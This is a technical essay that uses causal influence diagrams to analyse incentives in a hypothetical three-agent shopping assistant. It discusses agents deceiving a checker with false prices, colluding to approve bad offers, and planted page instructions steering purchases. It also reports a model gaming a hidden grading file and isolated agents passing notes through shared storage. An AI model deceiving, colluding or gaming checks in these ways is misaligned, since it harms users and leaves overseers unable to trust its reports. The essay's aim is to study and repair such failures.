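Pfeffer and Gal prove that the list is complete, on one condition about how the agents play. If a decision fits none of the four patterns, every option gives the agent the same expected score, whatever it has observed. They also prove that if a decision fits at least one pattern, there are some numbers for the graph under which the agent's expected score depends on the option it chooses.

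This is the closest the literature on these diagrams comes to a list of multi-agent failures. A check for missing links or for exposure to untrusted text finds one kind of fault, which the designer must already have in mind. Going through every pattern in a graph covers every reason any agent in it has to prefer one option to another, including reasons nobody had thought of. But the list contains only motives, which may be harmless, and a lot of harm happens without a motive, as when a researcher misreads a price.

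The condition is that all agents play what Pfeffer and Gal call well-distinguishing strategies. An agent with such a strategy never treats two situations differently because of information that has no bearing on its score. At least one Nash equilibrium always meets this condition, but others may not.

*Using Reasoning Patterns to Simplify Games* (Antos and Pfeffer, 2008) describes a card game that shows what the condition leaves out. In a version without the third player, player A sees whether a card is high, medium or low and tells player B, truthfully or not. B earns $30 for guessing the card correctly. A earns $10, $5 or $1 when B guesses high, medium or low. Because A's earnings don't depend on the actual card, a well-distinguishing A ignores it. The message then carries no information, so a well-distinguishing B ignores the message. It therefore doesn't matter what A says, and A's decision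 belongs to no reasoning pattern.

But in another equilibrium, A always says "high" and B always believes it. B is right one time in three, as often as if it guessed at random, so it has no reason to stop believing A. A earns $10 every time instead of a little over $5 on average. What A says makes a large difference to its earnings, although none of the four patterns holds.

A trained checker could easily pick up a habit like B's. If most shoes are fine, a checker that approves whenever the report contains the word "verified" may score as well as any other, and training would not select against the habit. The researcher would then have a reason to write "verified" that no list of patterns includes. Antos and Pfeffer thought the condition reasonable for computational agents but were unsure whether people meet it. Language models learned to write from people, and they react to tone and stock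 phrases, so I would group them with people and treat a decision with no pattern as only probably unimportant.

### The algorithm and its cost

The program that Antos and Pfeffer describe alternates between two phases. In the first, it tests each decision for direct effect, manipulation, signalling, and revealing or denying, in that order, and moves on to the next decision as soon as it finds one of these patterns. If it finds none, it replaces the decision with a chance node that picks each option with equal probability, and deletes the edges into it. In the second phase, it removes information links that are useless to the agents receiving them. Removing a link can eliminate a pattern, and replacing a decision can make a link useless, so the program repeats both phases until nothing changes. The order in which it examines the decisions doesn't affect the result.

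In the worst case, this takes time of order D²N²E for D decisions, N nodes and E edges. The purchasing assistant has 3 decisions, 11 nodes and 14 edges, so the formula gives about 15,000, which is trivial for a computer. A system with ten times as many of each would take up to 100,000 times as long, although Antos and Pfeffer expect real cases to run much faster than the bound.

To list all the patterns, the program keeps searching after it finds the first. According to Antos and Pfeffer in *Using Reasoning Patterns to Help Humans Solve Complex Games*, this takes time polynomial in the size of the graph and the number of patterns, which can be large in a densely connected system. The pycid library, described by Fox, Everitt and colleagues in *PyCID* (2021), can find reasoning patterns and relevance graphs, so nobody has to write the program from scratch.

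The analysis doesn't show how strong each pattern is. One that changes an agent's payoff by a thousandth of a point looks the same as one that dominates its behaviour, and some patterns in the graph turn out not to occur once the payoffs are known. For example, in a game where one side's gain is always the other's loss, neither side has a reason to signal anything, even if the graph contains paths for signalling.

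Some evidence suggests that the patterns capture considerations that matter in play. In an experiment with a repeated employer-and-worker game, Antos and Pfeffer offered some players advice generated from the patterns. Players who used the advice scored 37% higher on average than players who had no access to it or chose not to look. Because looking was optional, the players who used the advice may have scored higher partly because they were trying harder.

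### The patterns in the purchasing assistant

The table gives the result of each test on the original diagram, in which only the researcher sees the request and the page.

| Pattern | Researcher | Buyer | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | fails | fails | holds |
| Manipulation | holds | holds | fails |
| Signalling | fails | fails | fails |
| Revealing or denying | fails | fails | fails |

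The checker has a direct effect along K → S → score. It can't have any of the other patterns, because no other agent decides after it. Neither the researcher nor the buyer has a direct effect, because every path from their decisions to either score goes through the checker's approval.

The buyer manipulates the checker because its choice reaches the checker directly (B → K), the checker's approval determines the buyer's score, and the buyer's choice also affects the checker's score by a separate route (B → S → score). The designer may want this if it leads the buyer to propose shoes that suit the user so that the checker will approve them. The same pattern also covers the non-refundable deposit.

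The researcher manipulates the checker less directly. Its report changes what the buyer orders, which changes how well the result suits the user and therefore the score the checker would get for approving it (R → B → S → score). The researcher can also manipulate the buyer, because the report affects the checker's approval, which affects the buyer's score.

The most interesting result is that the researcher does not signal. It certainly knows things that the checker would like to know, and the path R ← I ← P → S → checker's score is open. But the request affects the researcher's own score only through its report, so the last condition fails. The same goes for the page. An agent whose whole job is to inform the others has no stake in what it informs them about. (Antos and Pfeffer's pseudocode is looser on this point and would report signalling for both the researcher and the buyer. The stricter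 test follows their own description, in which the information has to be of interest to both agents.)

Revealing or denying does not occur here because no agent controls what another agent can see of something else. It would occur if the researcher could choose how many of the seller's photographs to forward without having looked at them.

The researcher still has one pattern, which the second phase of the algorithm removes. This phase starts by treating every information link as useless and restores a link only if the observation could matter, given the links already restored. It immediately restores the link from the buyer's choice to the checker, because the order affects the user's satisfaction. It does not restore the links from the request and the page to the researcher, because neither the request nor the page is relevant to approval. Without those links, the report has no connection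 to the user or the shoes, so the algorithm also leaves out the links from the report to the buyer and the checker, and the researcher then influences nothing.

In one possible equilibrium, the researcher's reports are noise and the other two agents have learned to ignore them. The researcher can't improve matters by writing a careful report, because the others would ignore that too. Training may not end up there, and the report was possibly useful to the buyer in the one-agent analysis, which assumed that the checker might heed it. But a designer should worry that one of the three agents could become useless without any of the scores giving it a reason to change.

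Adding a link from the request to the checker partly restores the channel. As the one-agent tests found, the request then matters to both the researcher and the buyer through a path that bypasses the report (I → K → score). Signalling therefore holds between them, so the researcher has a reason to pass on the user's price limit and the buyer has a reason to use it.

This is the kind of signalling a designer would want. But when we run the second phase again, the links from the page to the researcher and from the report to the checker still don't come back. The researcher now has a reason to tell the buyer what the user asked for, but still has no reason to tell anybody what the shoes are like.

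### Deception

A signalling pattern alone does not establish that slanted reports are deceptive. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward et al., 2023) defines deception in causal games as intentionally causing another agent to hold a false belief that the deceiver does not share. It defines both belief and intention through behaviour, so that the definition can apply to a trained system. Roughly, an agent believes a statement if it acts as it would after observing that the statement was true, and it intends an outcome if bringing about that outcome was part of the reason for its choice.

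Some of the conditions for deception depend only on the graph. For the researcher to deceive the checker, its report must have a path to the checker's decision, and that decision must have a path back to the researcher's score. Otherwise the researcher would gain nothing from the false belief. The checker must also be unable to observe the truth directly. The purchasing assistant meets all three conditions for the price, since the checker sees neither the page nor the shop's records.

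Whether the researcher deceives the checker also depends on their policies. Suppose the page lists a price of $140 and the researcher reports $95. The researcher has deceived the checker if it read the price correctly but changed it because lower prices get approved, and the checker approves because it believes the price is $95. If the researcher misread the page, it hasn't deceived the checker, because it believed what it wrote.

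Suppose a researcher sends the same glowing report every time without looking at the page. It may have no belief about the shoes, but the definition only requires that it doesn't believe the report is true. It deceives a checker that still trusts the reports and forms a false belief from them, but not one that has learned to ignore them.

All of these cases have the same diagram. To tell them apart, a designer needs the agents' policies and a structural model to work out what each agent would have done if the facts, or its beliefs, had been different. Before the system is built, the designer can only assume or compute the policies. With a trained agent, the designer can experiment, for instance by changing the price on the page and checking whether the agent's report changes to match.

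Ward and colleagues also derive graphical criteria for deception. In experiments with reinforcement-learning agents and language models, they used their results to reduce deception by changing how the agents were trained. The language models deceived because their goal was to have an evaluator rate them as truthful. The purchasing assistant's researcher has a similar goal, since its points depend on the checker's opinion and not on the facts.

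### Collusion

Besides deceiving one another, agents can collude, which means that two or more of them coordinate to benefit themselves at the expense of somebody else, such as the user. For collusion to be worthwhile in the diagram, each partner must be able to benefit the other, so there must be a directed path from each partner's decision to the other's score. The researcher and the buyer meet this condition because the report affects the buyer's score through the checker (R → K → score), and the buyer's choice affects the researcher's score in the same way.

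The partners can manage without a channel for messages. Suppose a designer gives the buyer the page instead of the report, so that the checker has two separate opinions to compare. Four in five pairs of shoes are good. Approving a good pair adds 1 to the user's satisfaction and to the checker's score, approving a bad pair subtracts 1 from both, and a refusal leaves both at 0. The researcher and the buyer each gain a point for backing shoes that the checker approves, and lose a point for backing shoes that it refuses. The checker approves only if both back the shoes.

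If both agents back only good shoes, the system works as the designer intended. Neither has a reason to change alone, because an agent that backs a bad pair by itself loses a point. But if both back everything, neither has a reason to change alone either, because an agent that refused to back a bad pair would give up a point. The checker can't improve its score, because it sees two favourable opinions every time and would earn no points by refusing everything.

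| | Both back only good shoes | Both back everything |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher's average score | 0.8 | 1 |
| Buyer's average score | 0.8 | 1 |
| User's average satisfaction | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Both columns are Nash equilibria of the same graph with the same payoffs, so the designer can't predict from the paths or the payoffs which one will occur. That depends on how training proceeds. I expect joint training to favour the second column, because both agents do better in it, and two copies of one base model may more easily fall into the same habit.

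A link between the agents can make the problem worse. If the buyer sees the report as well as the page, it knows whether the researcher has backed a bad pair of shoes before it makes its own choice. If the researcher has, the buyer gains a point by backing the pair too and nothing by refusing. A researcher that has learned this can back bad shoes without risk. Cutting the link would remove that temptation, but both agents backing everything would still be an equilibrium.

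*Reasoning Patterns in Bayesian Games* (Antos and Pfeffer, 2011) applies the patterns to a case where somebody already suspects collusion. The members of an intelligence agency collect information, summarise it and pass it up to their superiors. Either none or exactly two of them are "confederates" trying to subvert the agency. A loyal member wants to know which pairs to fear most, and which to suspect after a false report appears somewhere in the graph.

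Antos and Pfeffer argue that the patterns give an answer with less computation than the usual approach of computing every equilibrium and comparing each with what the members have done. Members whose decisions involve manipulation, signalling or revealing and denying are better placed to be confederates, and the patterns also show which variable each of them might falsify. This analysis doesn't require exact payoffs. It narrows down the suspects, but the problem assumes from the start that two members may be working together, and the patterns don't make that any more or less likely.

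A designer can also redraw two agents as one, add their scores together, and repeat the one-agent tests. Suppose the researcher could post reviews that helped only the buyer's score. On its own, it would have no incentive to post them. The merged diagram has a path from posting to the combined score, which may create an instrumental control incentive. The researcher would act on this only if it gained something from helping the buyer, such as a favour in return on a later purchase. A diagram that covers only one purchase won't include that favour.

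As with the other tests, the absence of a path is better evidence than its presence. If neither agent can affect the other's score by any route, they have nothing to offer each other. But this holds only for routes in the diagram, and agents in running systems have communicated when their designers meant them to be isolated. Two agents that write to the same disk, read the same web page or share a memory file may have a channel that the diagram omits, and no test on the diagram will find it.

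## Putting numbers on the diagram and comparing repairs

The checks on the purchasing assistant found more faults than most designers would want to fix at once. The graph shows that each fault is possible, but not how often it would happen or how much harm it would do. A designer needs at least rough estimates of both to decide which faults to fix first.

### The faults found so far

The letters again stand for the typed request (I), the web page (T), the report (R), the buyer's choice (B), the checker's approval (K) and how well the result suits the user (S).

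| Fault | Path that shows it | Who is harmed | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer and the checker never see the request | no edge I → B or I → K | the user | approved orders that break a limit in the request |
| A stranger's text can steer a purchase | T → R → B and T → R → K | the user and the operator | a planted instruction on a test page changes the order |
| The researcher has no reason to describe the shoes | every path from T to its score is closed | the user and the checker | the report stays the same when a tester swaps the page |
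| The researcher can gain from a false report | R → K → researcher's score, with no edge T → K | the checker and the user | the reported price drops below the real one when low prices win approval |
| The buyer can force the checker's hand | B → K → buyer's score and B → S → checker's score | the user | the buyer pays a non-refundable deposit before asking for approval |
| The researcher and the buyer can become lenient together | R → K → buyer's score and B → K → researcher's score | the user | each backs bad offers only when its partner does too |

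Most of these observations need a trained agent to experiment on. Until there is one, the designer can estimate how often each fault would occur and multiply that by the loss it would cause. For example, if one order in twenty breaks a price limit, and each broken limit loses the user 1 point, the missing request links lose the user an average of 0.05 points per order. This method doesn't work when the agents adapt to one another, because the frequency of the fault then depends on the policies they settle on.

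### A case worked by hand

Suppose every offer is either good or bad, and the web page shows which. The buyer forwards every offer, so the result depends only on the researcher and the checker. The checker sees the report but not the page. The researcher earns 1 whenever the checker approves. The checker earns 1 for approving a good offer, −1 for approving a bad one and 0 for refusing, and the user's satisfaction is scored the same way.

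If the checker approves one wording more often than another, the researcher will use that wording for every offer. At a Nash equilibrium, every report the researcher sends therefore has the same chance of approval, regardless of the shoes' quality. A report may still hint at quality, but never strongly enough to change the verdict, so the checker does no better than if it knew only the share of good offers, p. On average, it earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 by approving everything and 0 by refusing everything.

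If 60% of offers are good, the checker approves everything and gets an average payoff of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and four users in ten get bad shoes. If 40% are good, approving everything would average −0.2, so the checker refuses everything and averages 0, and no user gets any shoes. With the same graph and payoffs, the checker approves every bad offer in the first case and refuses every good one in the second.

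A checker that could tell good offers from bad ones would average p points per offer, which is 0.6 in one case and 0.4 in the other. The fault therefore lowers the average by 0.4 points in both cases. In general, the loss is the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is also the value of information of the page for the checker. A designer who knows only that p is between 40% and 60% can't predict which failure will occur, but does know that fixing the fault would gain at least 0.4 points per offer, or eight times as much as fixing the missing request links. If 95% of offers are good, fixing either fault would gain only 0.05 points per offer.

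Designers rarely know such numbers exactly. Vonk, Kononova and colleagues (2026) had the same problem in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams to Hybrid Threat Modeling*, which models a cyber attack by one state on another's critical infrastructure. They consulted policy experts and the literature on what each of five countermeasures would cost, how well it would deter the attacker and how much it would limit the damage. They turned the answers into probability distributions, ran 1,000 variants of a two-agent diagram with numbers drawn from those distributions, and tested which inputs mattered most. A designer could do the same with the share of good offers and the loss from a bad pair, and prefer a repair that does well in most of the draws.

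### Two repairs compared

One repair is to let the checker read the page, which adds the edge T → K. The checker then approves the good offers and refuses the rest. If 60% of offers are good, this raises its average from 0.2 to 0.6.

The new edge also exposes the checker directly to untrusted text. If the checker can only approve or refuse, the possible damage is limited. Even if the page of every bad offer tricked it into approving, its average would only fall back to 0.2, the same as in the original design. (At 40%, the checker would do worse than refusing everything if attacks succeeded on over two-thirds of the bad offers.) But if the checker can also change the delivery address, and each successful attack loses the user 20 points, successful attacks on one offer in fifty would wipe out the whole gain, since 0.02 × 20 = 0.4.

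A safer version uses the yes-or-no compromise from FIDES. A separate model reads the page and gives the checker only a yes or no on whether the shoes are good. If that answer is right 90% of the time, the checker averages 0.6 × 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.5. The same attacks on one offer in fifty can no longer redirect the delivery, so they reduce the average only to about 0.48.

Another repair keeps the links unchanged but scores the researcher on S, the user's satisfaction, instead of on approvals. The researcher and the checker now have the same objective. In one equilibrium, the researcher reports honestly, the checker acts on the reports, and both average 0.6. But the equilibrium in which the checker ignores the reports remains. In that one, the researcher writes the same report every time, the checker approves everything, and both average 0.2, as before the repair.

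| Design | Checker's average if 60% of offers are good | If 40% are good |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2 | 0 |
| Checker reads the page, no attacks | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Checker gets a yes-or-no answer, no attacks | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Researcher scored on S, checker uses the reports | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Researcher scored on S, checker ignores the reports | 0.2 | 0 |

The new score makes a good outcome possible but doesn't guarantee it. Letting the checker read the page doesn't have this weakness, because the checker no longer depends on the researcher for information about the shoes.

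### Which equilibrium the agents reach

Equilibrium selection is the problem of working out which of several equilibria a group of agents will reach. Game theorists have proposed stricter definitions of equilibrium that rule out the less plausible ones, and Hammond and colleagues adapted two of these definitions to multi-agent influence diagrams in a 2021 paper.

An equilibrium is subgame perfect if its policies are also an equilibrium in every part of the game that can be solved on its own. This rules out threats that an agent would not carry out. Hammond and colleagues (2023) give an example with two warehouse robots. Robot one fulfils orders either quickly or slowly, and breaks something a third of the time when it is quick. Robot two sees robot one's speed and decides whether to patrol. On patrol it can repair breakages, but half the time it gets in robot one's way and the order fails.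 Robot one earns 5 for a quick order or 2 for a slow one, and loses 3 for a breakage. Robot two earns 6 if everything ends up in working order and loses 1 for patrolling. These are the average payoffs, with robot one's first.

| | Robot two patrols | Robot two doesn't patrol |
|---|---|---|
| Robot one moves quickly | 1.5, 5 | 4, 4 |
| Robot one moves slowly | 1, 5 | 2, 6 |

In one equilibrium, robot two always patrols and robot one moves quickly. But if robot one moved slowly, robot two would earn 6 by staying put and only 5 by patrolling, so its policy of always patrolling is an empty threat. In the subgame perfect equilibrium, robot two patrols only when robot one moves quickly. Robot one then moves slowly, because that earns it 2 instead of 1.5, and both robots are better off than in the first equilibrium.

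The other definition, trembling hand perfection, requires each policy to remain a best reply when the other agents occasionally make mistakes. This requirement can select the worse outcome. In an example from the 2021 paper, two governments' security agencies each decide whether to attack the other's computers. In one equilibrium neither attacks, and in another both attack and both suffer damage. Only the second meets the requirement, because an agency that holds back suffers badly if the other attacks by mistake and gains nothing if the other doesn't attack.

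Neither definition removes the equilibrium in which the checker ignores the reports. Subgame perfection doesn't rule it out because the researcher and the checker each need to know the other's policy, so neither decision can be solved alone. Trembles don't rule it out either if the researcher's slips are unrelated to the shoes, because an odd report is then no more informative than a usual one. In another equilibrium, the researcher writes "avoid these" about good shoes and the checker approves exactly those shoes. This equilibrium also averages 0.6, but its reports would badly mislead an employee who read them.

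Where training starts probably matters more than any of these definitions. A checker first trained on truthful, human-written reports has a reason to read the researcher's reports, which gives the researcher a reason to keep its own reports truthful.

### Steering a group through one agent

A designer can also change the payoffs slightly so that the unwanted outcome is no longer an equilibrium. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this by giving one agent an extra objective. All the agents share a reward for the main task, and several equilibria achieve that task equally well. The chosen agent also earns a reward for a second outcome that the designer wants and that doesn't conflict with the task. If the other agents learn to work with it, the group moves towards an equilibrium that achieves both the task and the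 second outcome.

In their implementation, a small additional network takes the chosen agent's observations and a measure of the second outcome, and passes a signal to the part of the agent that estimates how good its options are. They prove that at least one intervention of this kind never lowers the probability of the desired result, under technical conditions on how that probability varies. The proof doesn't show that training will find a good one.

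They tested the method in a simulated navigation task and in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Hanabi is a suitable test because groups can settle on many conventions for giving hints, some much better than others. The extra reward was for following a human convention called "5 Save". With the intervention, the group adopted and kept the convention, while groups trained by the ordinary algorithms did not.

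The most surprising result is that guiding every agent did about as well on the main task but often failed to produce the second outcome. Liu and colleagues attribute this failure to the difficulty of learning compatible goals for several agents at once. When they kept the extra reward but removed the additional network, the agents still achieved the second outcome but did worse on the main task. The results come from five training runs per setting, and the tasks are very different from those a system of language models would handle.

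Liu and colleagues also used relevance graphs to predict which training methods would work. Without the intervention, the agents need to know one another's policies, so the relevance graph has a cycle, which should cause trouble for agents that learn separately. The intervention removes the cycle. In the experiments, agents trained separately with the intervention did about as well as agents trained together, or better. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes the designer has the right graph, and that they studied only one chosen agent at a time.

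This method applies to the purchasing assistant only after the designer has scored the researcher on S, which gives it the same goal as the checker. Suppose an auditor then inspects one offer in ten and gives the researcher 1 point if its report judged the shoes correctly, an average bonus of 0.1 points per offer. Even if the checker ignored the reports, the researcher would now report honestly to earn the bonus. The checker would then have a reason to use the reports, so there is no longer an equilibrium in which it ignores them.

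The backwards code remains an equilibrium, because a researcher that abandoned it alone would lose a point of satisfaction on each offer and gain only 0.1. An average bonus above 1 would remove that equilibrium too and leave only the honest one. If the researcher still earned a point for each approval, a bonus of 0.1 would be too small to make it honest, since it could earn a point by calling bad shoes good. An audit also rewards reports that match the auditor's beliefs, so a researcher might learn to predict the auditor's mistakes.

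### What each kind of repair can break

Adding a link gives an agent information it can use, but it may also bring in untrusted text or spread private details. If a link is cut, the agent loses that link's value of information. In the example at 60%, a checker that relied on the page would lose 0.4 per offer without it.

Changing a score gives the agent something new to influence. Once the researcher is scored on S, the path R → K → S → score gives it a reason to make the result suit the user, as the repair intends. But if the operator measures satisfaction by star ratings, a researcher that can message the user might score higher by asking for five stars than by finding better shoes.

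#### Path-specific objectives

Sometimes a designer wants an agent to pursue a score without using a particular variable to raise it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call a variable delicate if it is hard to say what value it should have and an agent could easily do harm by deliberately influencing it. A person's political beliefs are an example. Rewarding the agent for producing the "right" beliefs would be no better than letting it manipulate them, so the paper's method removes the incentive to influence beliefs.

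The method credits the agent only with effects that don't pass through the delicate variable. Let Z be that variable and ā a default action, such as doing nothing. When the agent considers an action a, its objective is

E[U with Z set to Z_ā | a],

where Z_ā is the value Z would have had under the default action. Training on this objective is equivalent to training in a diagram without the edges through which the action reaches Z. No directed path then runs from the action through Z to the score, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on Z.

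In the first test, an agent is heading for an ice cream that is melting. The long way earns 1. The short way earns 10, but someone is standing on it, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent does so. When the person's position is the delicate variable, the agent calculates as if the person would stay on the path whatever it did, so it sees no gain in pushing and takes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way, because it ignores only its own influence on the person's position and still responds to where the person actually is.

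The designer must supply a value for Z_ā, and can do so by simulating what would happen under a trusted default policy, forecasting how the variable usually changes, or freezing it at its present value. Several older repairs are forms of freezing. One scores a recommender on clicks predicted from a fixed model of the user. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* describes another, for agents that might tamper with their own reward, in which the agent simulates the future and judges it by the current reward rule. Real experiments usually can't identify these effects over more than one time step, so the designer needs a simulator or additional assumptions.

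The repair guarantees safety only if the delicate variable is also stable, meaning it is unlikely to change for the worse when nobody is trying to change it. Farquhar and colleagues showed this by simulating a recommender whose users became more interested in whatever topics they saw. Over 100 runs, all three ways of choosing Z_ā slowed the change in users' preferences without noticeably hurting accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time. But preferences still drifted. Even a recommender that chose topics at random caused some drift, and an accurate one causes more because it keeps showing people what they already like.

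If the purchasing assistant's researcher can message the user and earns S, the delicate variable could be what the user wants. The designer would then score satisfaction against the wishes the user would have had without the messages. The researcher would gain nothing by talking people into liking what is in the catalogue, but it would also get no credit for useful advice, such as telling someone with blisters why they might prefer wider shoes.

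#### Counterfactual oracles

An agent that makes predictions can raise its score by making them come true. Suppose the researcher also forecasts whether a pair of shoes will sell out today, and earns 1 point if the forecast is right. The shoes have a 30% chance of selling out if nobody reads the forecast or if it says that stock will last. If it says they will sell out, shoppers rush to buy them and the chance rises to 90%. Forecasting a sell-out earns 0.9 points on average, against 0.7 for saying that stock will last, so the researcher learns to forecast a sell-out every day and cause a rush.

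A counterfactual oracle, which Armstrong proposed in 2017, earns reward according to what would have happened if nobody had read its answer. Forecasting a sell-out now earns 0.3 on average, and forecasting that stock will last still earns 0.7, so the oracle no longer has an incentive to cause a rush. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* represents this with a twin network, in which the state of the world appears twice. The two copies share outside causes, but the answer affects only the actual world, and the score depends only on the world in which nobody read the answer, so no directed path runs from the answer through the actual world to the score.

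An operator can train such a system by hiding randomly chosen answers and rewarding it only for those. If the operator hides one forecast in twenty, the system gets a twentieth of the feedback and some users go without a forecast. The system also predicts what would happen if nobody read its forecast, so the forecast can be wrong when people do read it.

### What the software computes and what it costs

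A designer can do most of this arithmetic with the PyCID library by Fox and colleagues. Besides handling relevance graphs and reasoning patterns, it can find the four single-agent incentives from the graph alone. If the designer adds probabilities and payoffs, it can also compute an agent's best policy and expected score, the value of information in points, the effect of an intervention, and Nash and subgame perfect equilibria. The incentive tests still cover only diagrams with one decision, according to the library's package page.

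The example with the silent researcher can be written in a few lines. The buyer is left out because the buyer forwards everything, and quality (Q) has an arrow directly to the report because the page reveals the quality.

```
import pycid
game = pycid.MACID(
    [("Q", "R"), ("R", "K"), ("K", "UR"), ("Q", "UK"), ("K", "UK")],
    agent_decisions={1: ["R"], 2: ["K"]},
    agent_utilities={1: ["UR"], 2: ["UK"]},
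)
game.add_cpds(
    Q=pycid.bernoulli(0.6), R=[0, 1], K=[0, 1],
    UR=lambda K: K,
    UK=lambda Q, K: K * (2 * Q - 1),
)
game.get_ne("enumpure")
```

The last line searches for every equilibrium in which nobody randomises. (Version 0.8 removed the commands that the 2021 paper uses for this, so code copied from the paper will fail.) A hand count gives four equilibria, and the checker averages 0.2 in all of them. To score the researcher on satisfaction, the designer adds an edge from Q to UR and gives UR the same formula as UK. There are again four equilibria, but the checker now averages 0.6 in two of them.

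How much computation a question takes depends on whether it needs numbers. Fox, MacDermott and colleagues (2023) note in *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* that testing whether one decision is relevant to another takes time proportional to the number of nodes and edges. Finding equilibria is much harder because the number of possible policies grows rapidly as agents see more. An agent that chooses between two options based on n yes-or-no observations can face 2ⁿ situations, so it has 2 to the power of 2ⁿ non-random policies.

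If every variable in the purchasing assistant has two values, the researcher has 16 policies, the buyer 4 and the checker 16, which makes 1,024 combinations. If the designer lets all three agents see the request and the page, the total rises to 268,435,456. Adding another agent multiplies the total by that agent's number of policies.

The relevance graph can shrink this search. When all three agents see the request and the page, the graph has no cycle, so settling their policies in turn takes 16 + 8 + 4 = 28 choices between two options instead of a search through 268 million combinations. PyCID uses the same idea. It solves each group of mutually dependent decisions separately, and passes a group to Gambit, an established game solver, only if the group contains more than one decision. Hammond and colleagues show that this never takes more computation than solving the whole game at once and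 often takes exponentially less.

Real reports and web pages can take far more than two values, so a calculation like this requires sorting them into a few categories, such as "recommends" and "warns". The probability tables can also get large, since a variable with ten yes-or-no parents needs 1,024 rows. Drawing fewer edges helps with both problems.

The solver may also find no equilibrium if an agent forgets what it did earlier. In an example from Fox and colleagues, Bob plays matching pennies against Alice, a game in which each player tries to outguess the other. Bob has to submit his move in advance and confirm it on the day, but he can't remember what he submitted, and he forfeits if the two moves differ. If he always plays the same side, Alice can predict it, and if he tosses a coin each time, he forfeits half his games. An equilibrium exists if he can toss one coin at the start and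 follow it both times. Two calls to a language model with no shared memory have the same problem, and a note that both can read would solve it.

### Running every check again after a repair

A repair changes the game, so the agents may learn different policies. Hammond and colleagues distinguish interventions made after the agents have fixed their policies from those made before. If the policies are already fixed, the designer can change one variable and trace the effect through the graph. If the agents will adapt, as they always will when the repair is made before the system is built, the designer has to compute the equilibria again.

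Improving one robot can make the warehouse design worse once the robots retrain. Suppose an engineer improves robot two's steering so that it gets in the way a quarter of the time instead of half. If the robots keep their policies, nothing changes, because robot one moves slowly and robot two doesn't patrol. But if they retrain, moving quickly now earns robot one 5 × 0.75 − 1 = 2.75 even when robot two patrols, compared with 2 for moving slowly. Robot one therefore speeds up, breakages rise from none to a third of runs, and robot two's average falls from 6 to 5.

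Repairs to the purchasing assistant also change the results of the graph tests, sometimes for agents that the repair didn't touch.

| Check | Original | After adding T → K | After scoring the researcher on S |
|---|---|---|---|
| How untrusted text reaches the checker | through the report | directly and through the report | through the report |
| Is the page useful to the researcher? | no | possibly | possibly |
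| Could the researcher gain by influencing S? | no | no | possibly |
| Does the buyer need the researcher's policy? | no | yes | no |

Letting the checker read the page doesn't change what the buyer sees or how the buyer is scored, so a designer might rerun only the checks on the checker and miss the result in the last row. Rerunning all the checks on a graph with eleven nodes takes almost no time.

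## What a diagram leaves out

Rerunning the checks can't reveal an edge that the designer never drew, and a capable agent can open a channel that nobody planned.

### Missing edges

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes an unfinished version of OpenAI's o3 model working in an environment that contained a hidden grading file. The model added an irrelevant piece of code to its answer because the file checked for that code. A diagram drawn beforehand would probably have shown a link to the model from the user's instructions but none from the grading file. Similarly, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart during a test exchanged messages.

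Suppose the researcher and the checker in the purchasing assistant can both open a shared folder that the designer forgot about. The researcher, which has seen the request (I) and the page (T), leaves a note (M) there. The checker reads the note before it decides on approval (K), and the buyer never opens the folder. Three of the seven earlier results are then wrong, provided the note can differ from the report (R). A note that only copied the report would change nothing, because the checker already sees the report.

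| Earlier result | With the note | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer and the checker have no direct link from the request | still true | the checker sees only what the researcher wrote about it |
| The seller's text reaches the checker only through the report | false | T → M → K |
| The researcher could ignore the request and the page | still true | they affect approval only through what the researcher writes |
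| The researcher gains nothing by making the result suit the user | still true | S still leads only to the checker's score |
| A buyer that saw the request could ignore it | false | I → M → K → buyer's score is open |
| The buyer doesn't need the researcher's policy | false | the researcher's rule for the note affects approval |
| The checker doesn't need the buyer's policy | still true | the buyer still knows only the report, which the checker also reads |

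Because the first result is false, a filter on the report would no longer keep a seller's instructions away from the checker. The second result can be wrong by a large number of points. Suppose the designer has given the buyer the request, the shoes cost $140, and half of users have a limit of $100 while half have a limit of $200. The report leaves out the limit, but the note includes it. The checker approves an order only if the shoes are within the limit, and approves a proposal to buy nothing only if they aren't. A buyer that ignores the request gets approval half the time whatever it proposes, while one that reads the request gets approval every time. The request is therefore worth 0.5 points per offer to the buyer, although the test on the original graph put its value at zero whatever the numbers.

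If a diagram leaves out an edge, its warnings usually still hold, but its clean results, which are more useful, may not. Adding an edge can open a route but can't close one, unless the edge gives an agent something new to observe, since an observation can close a path.

Health researchers, who use similar graphs to plan studies, have had the same argument. *Lost without a cause* concedes that nobody can draw a perfect graph, but argues that a carefully drawn one lets readers inspect its assumptions. Readers can do that properly only if researchers give their reasons. *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals* examined 72 such graphs and found that 50 came with no justification for their edges and only 11 with citations to published evidence.

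In a diagram of a planned AI system, the missing edges need justification most. The purchasing assistant's diagram has 55 pairs of nodes and 14 edges, which leaves 41 missing edges to justify. A good justification is that the buyer agent's account has no permission to open a particular folder. Saying that the agent has no need to open the folder is a poor justification, because it assumes how the agent will behave, which the diagram is supposed to predict.

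### What happens inside the nodes

One reader of *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) said in an online comment that they didn't find such diagrams very useful, because each box stands for a complicated function, and the functions usually hold far more information about a system than the connections do. The reader also found the diagrams hard to compare, since two of them divided their systems into parts in quite different ways. One showed a system that infers what a human wants from the human's actions, and the other a method in which weaker systems help train a stronger one.

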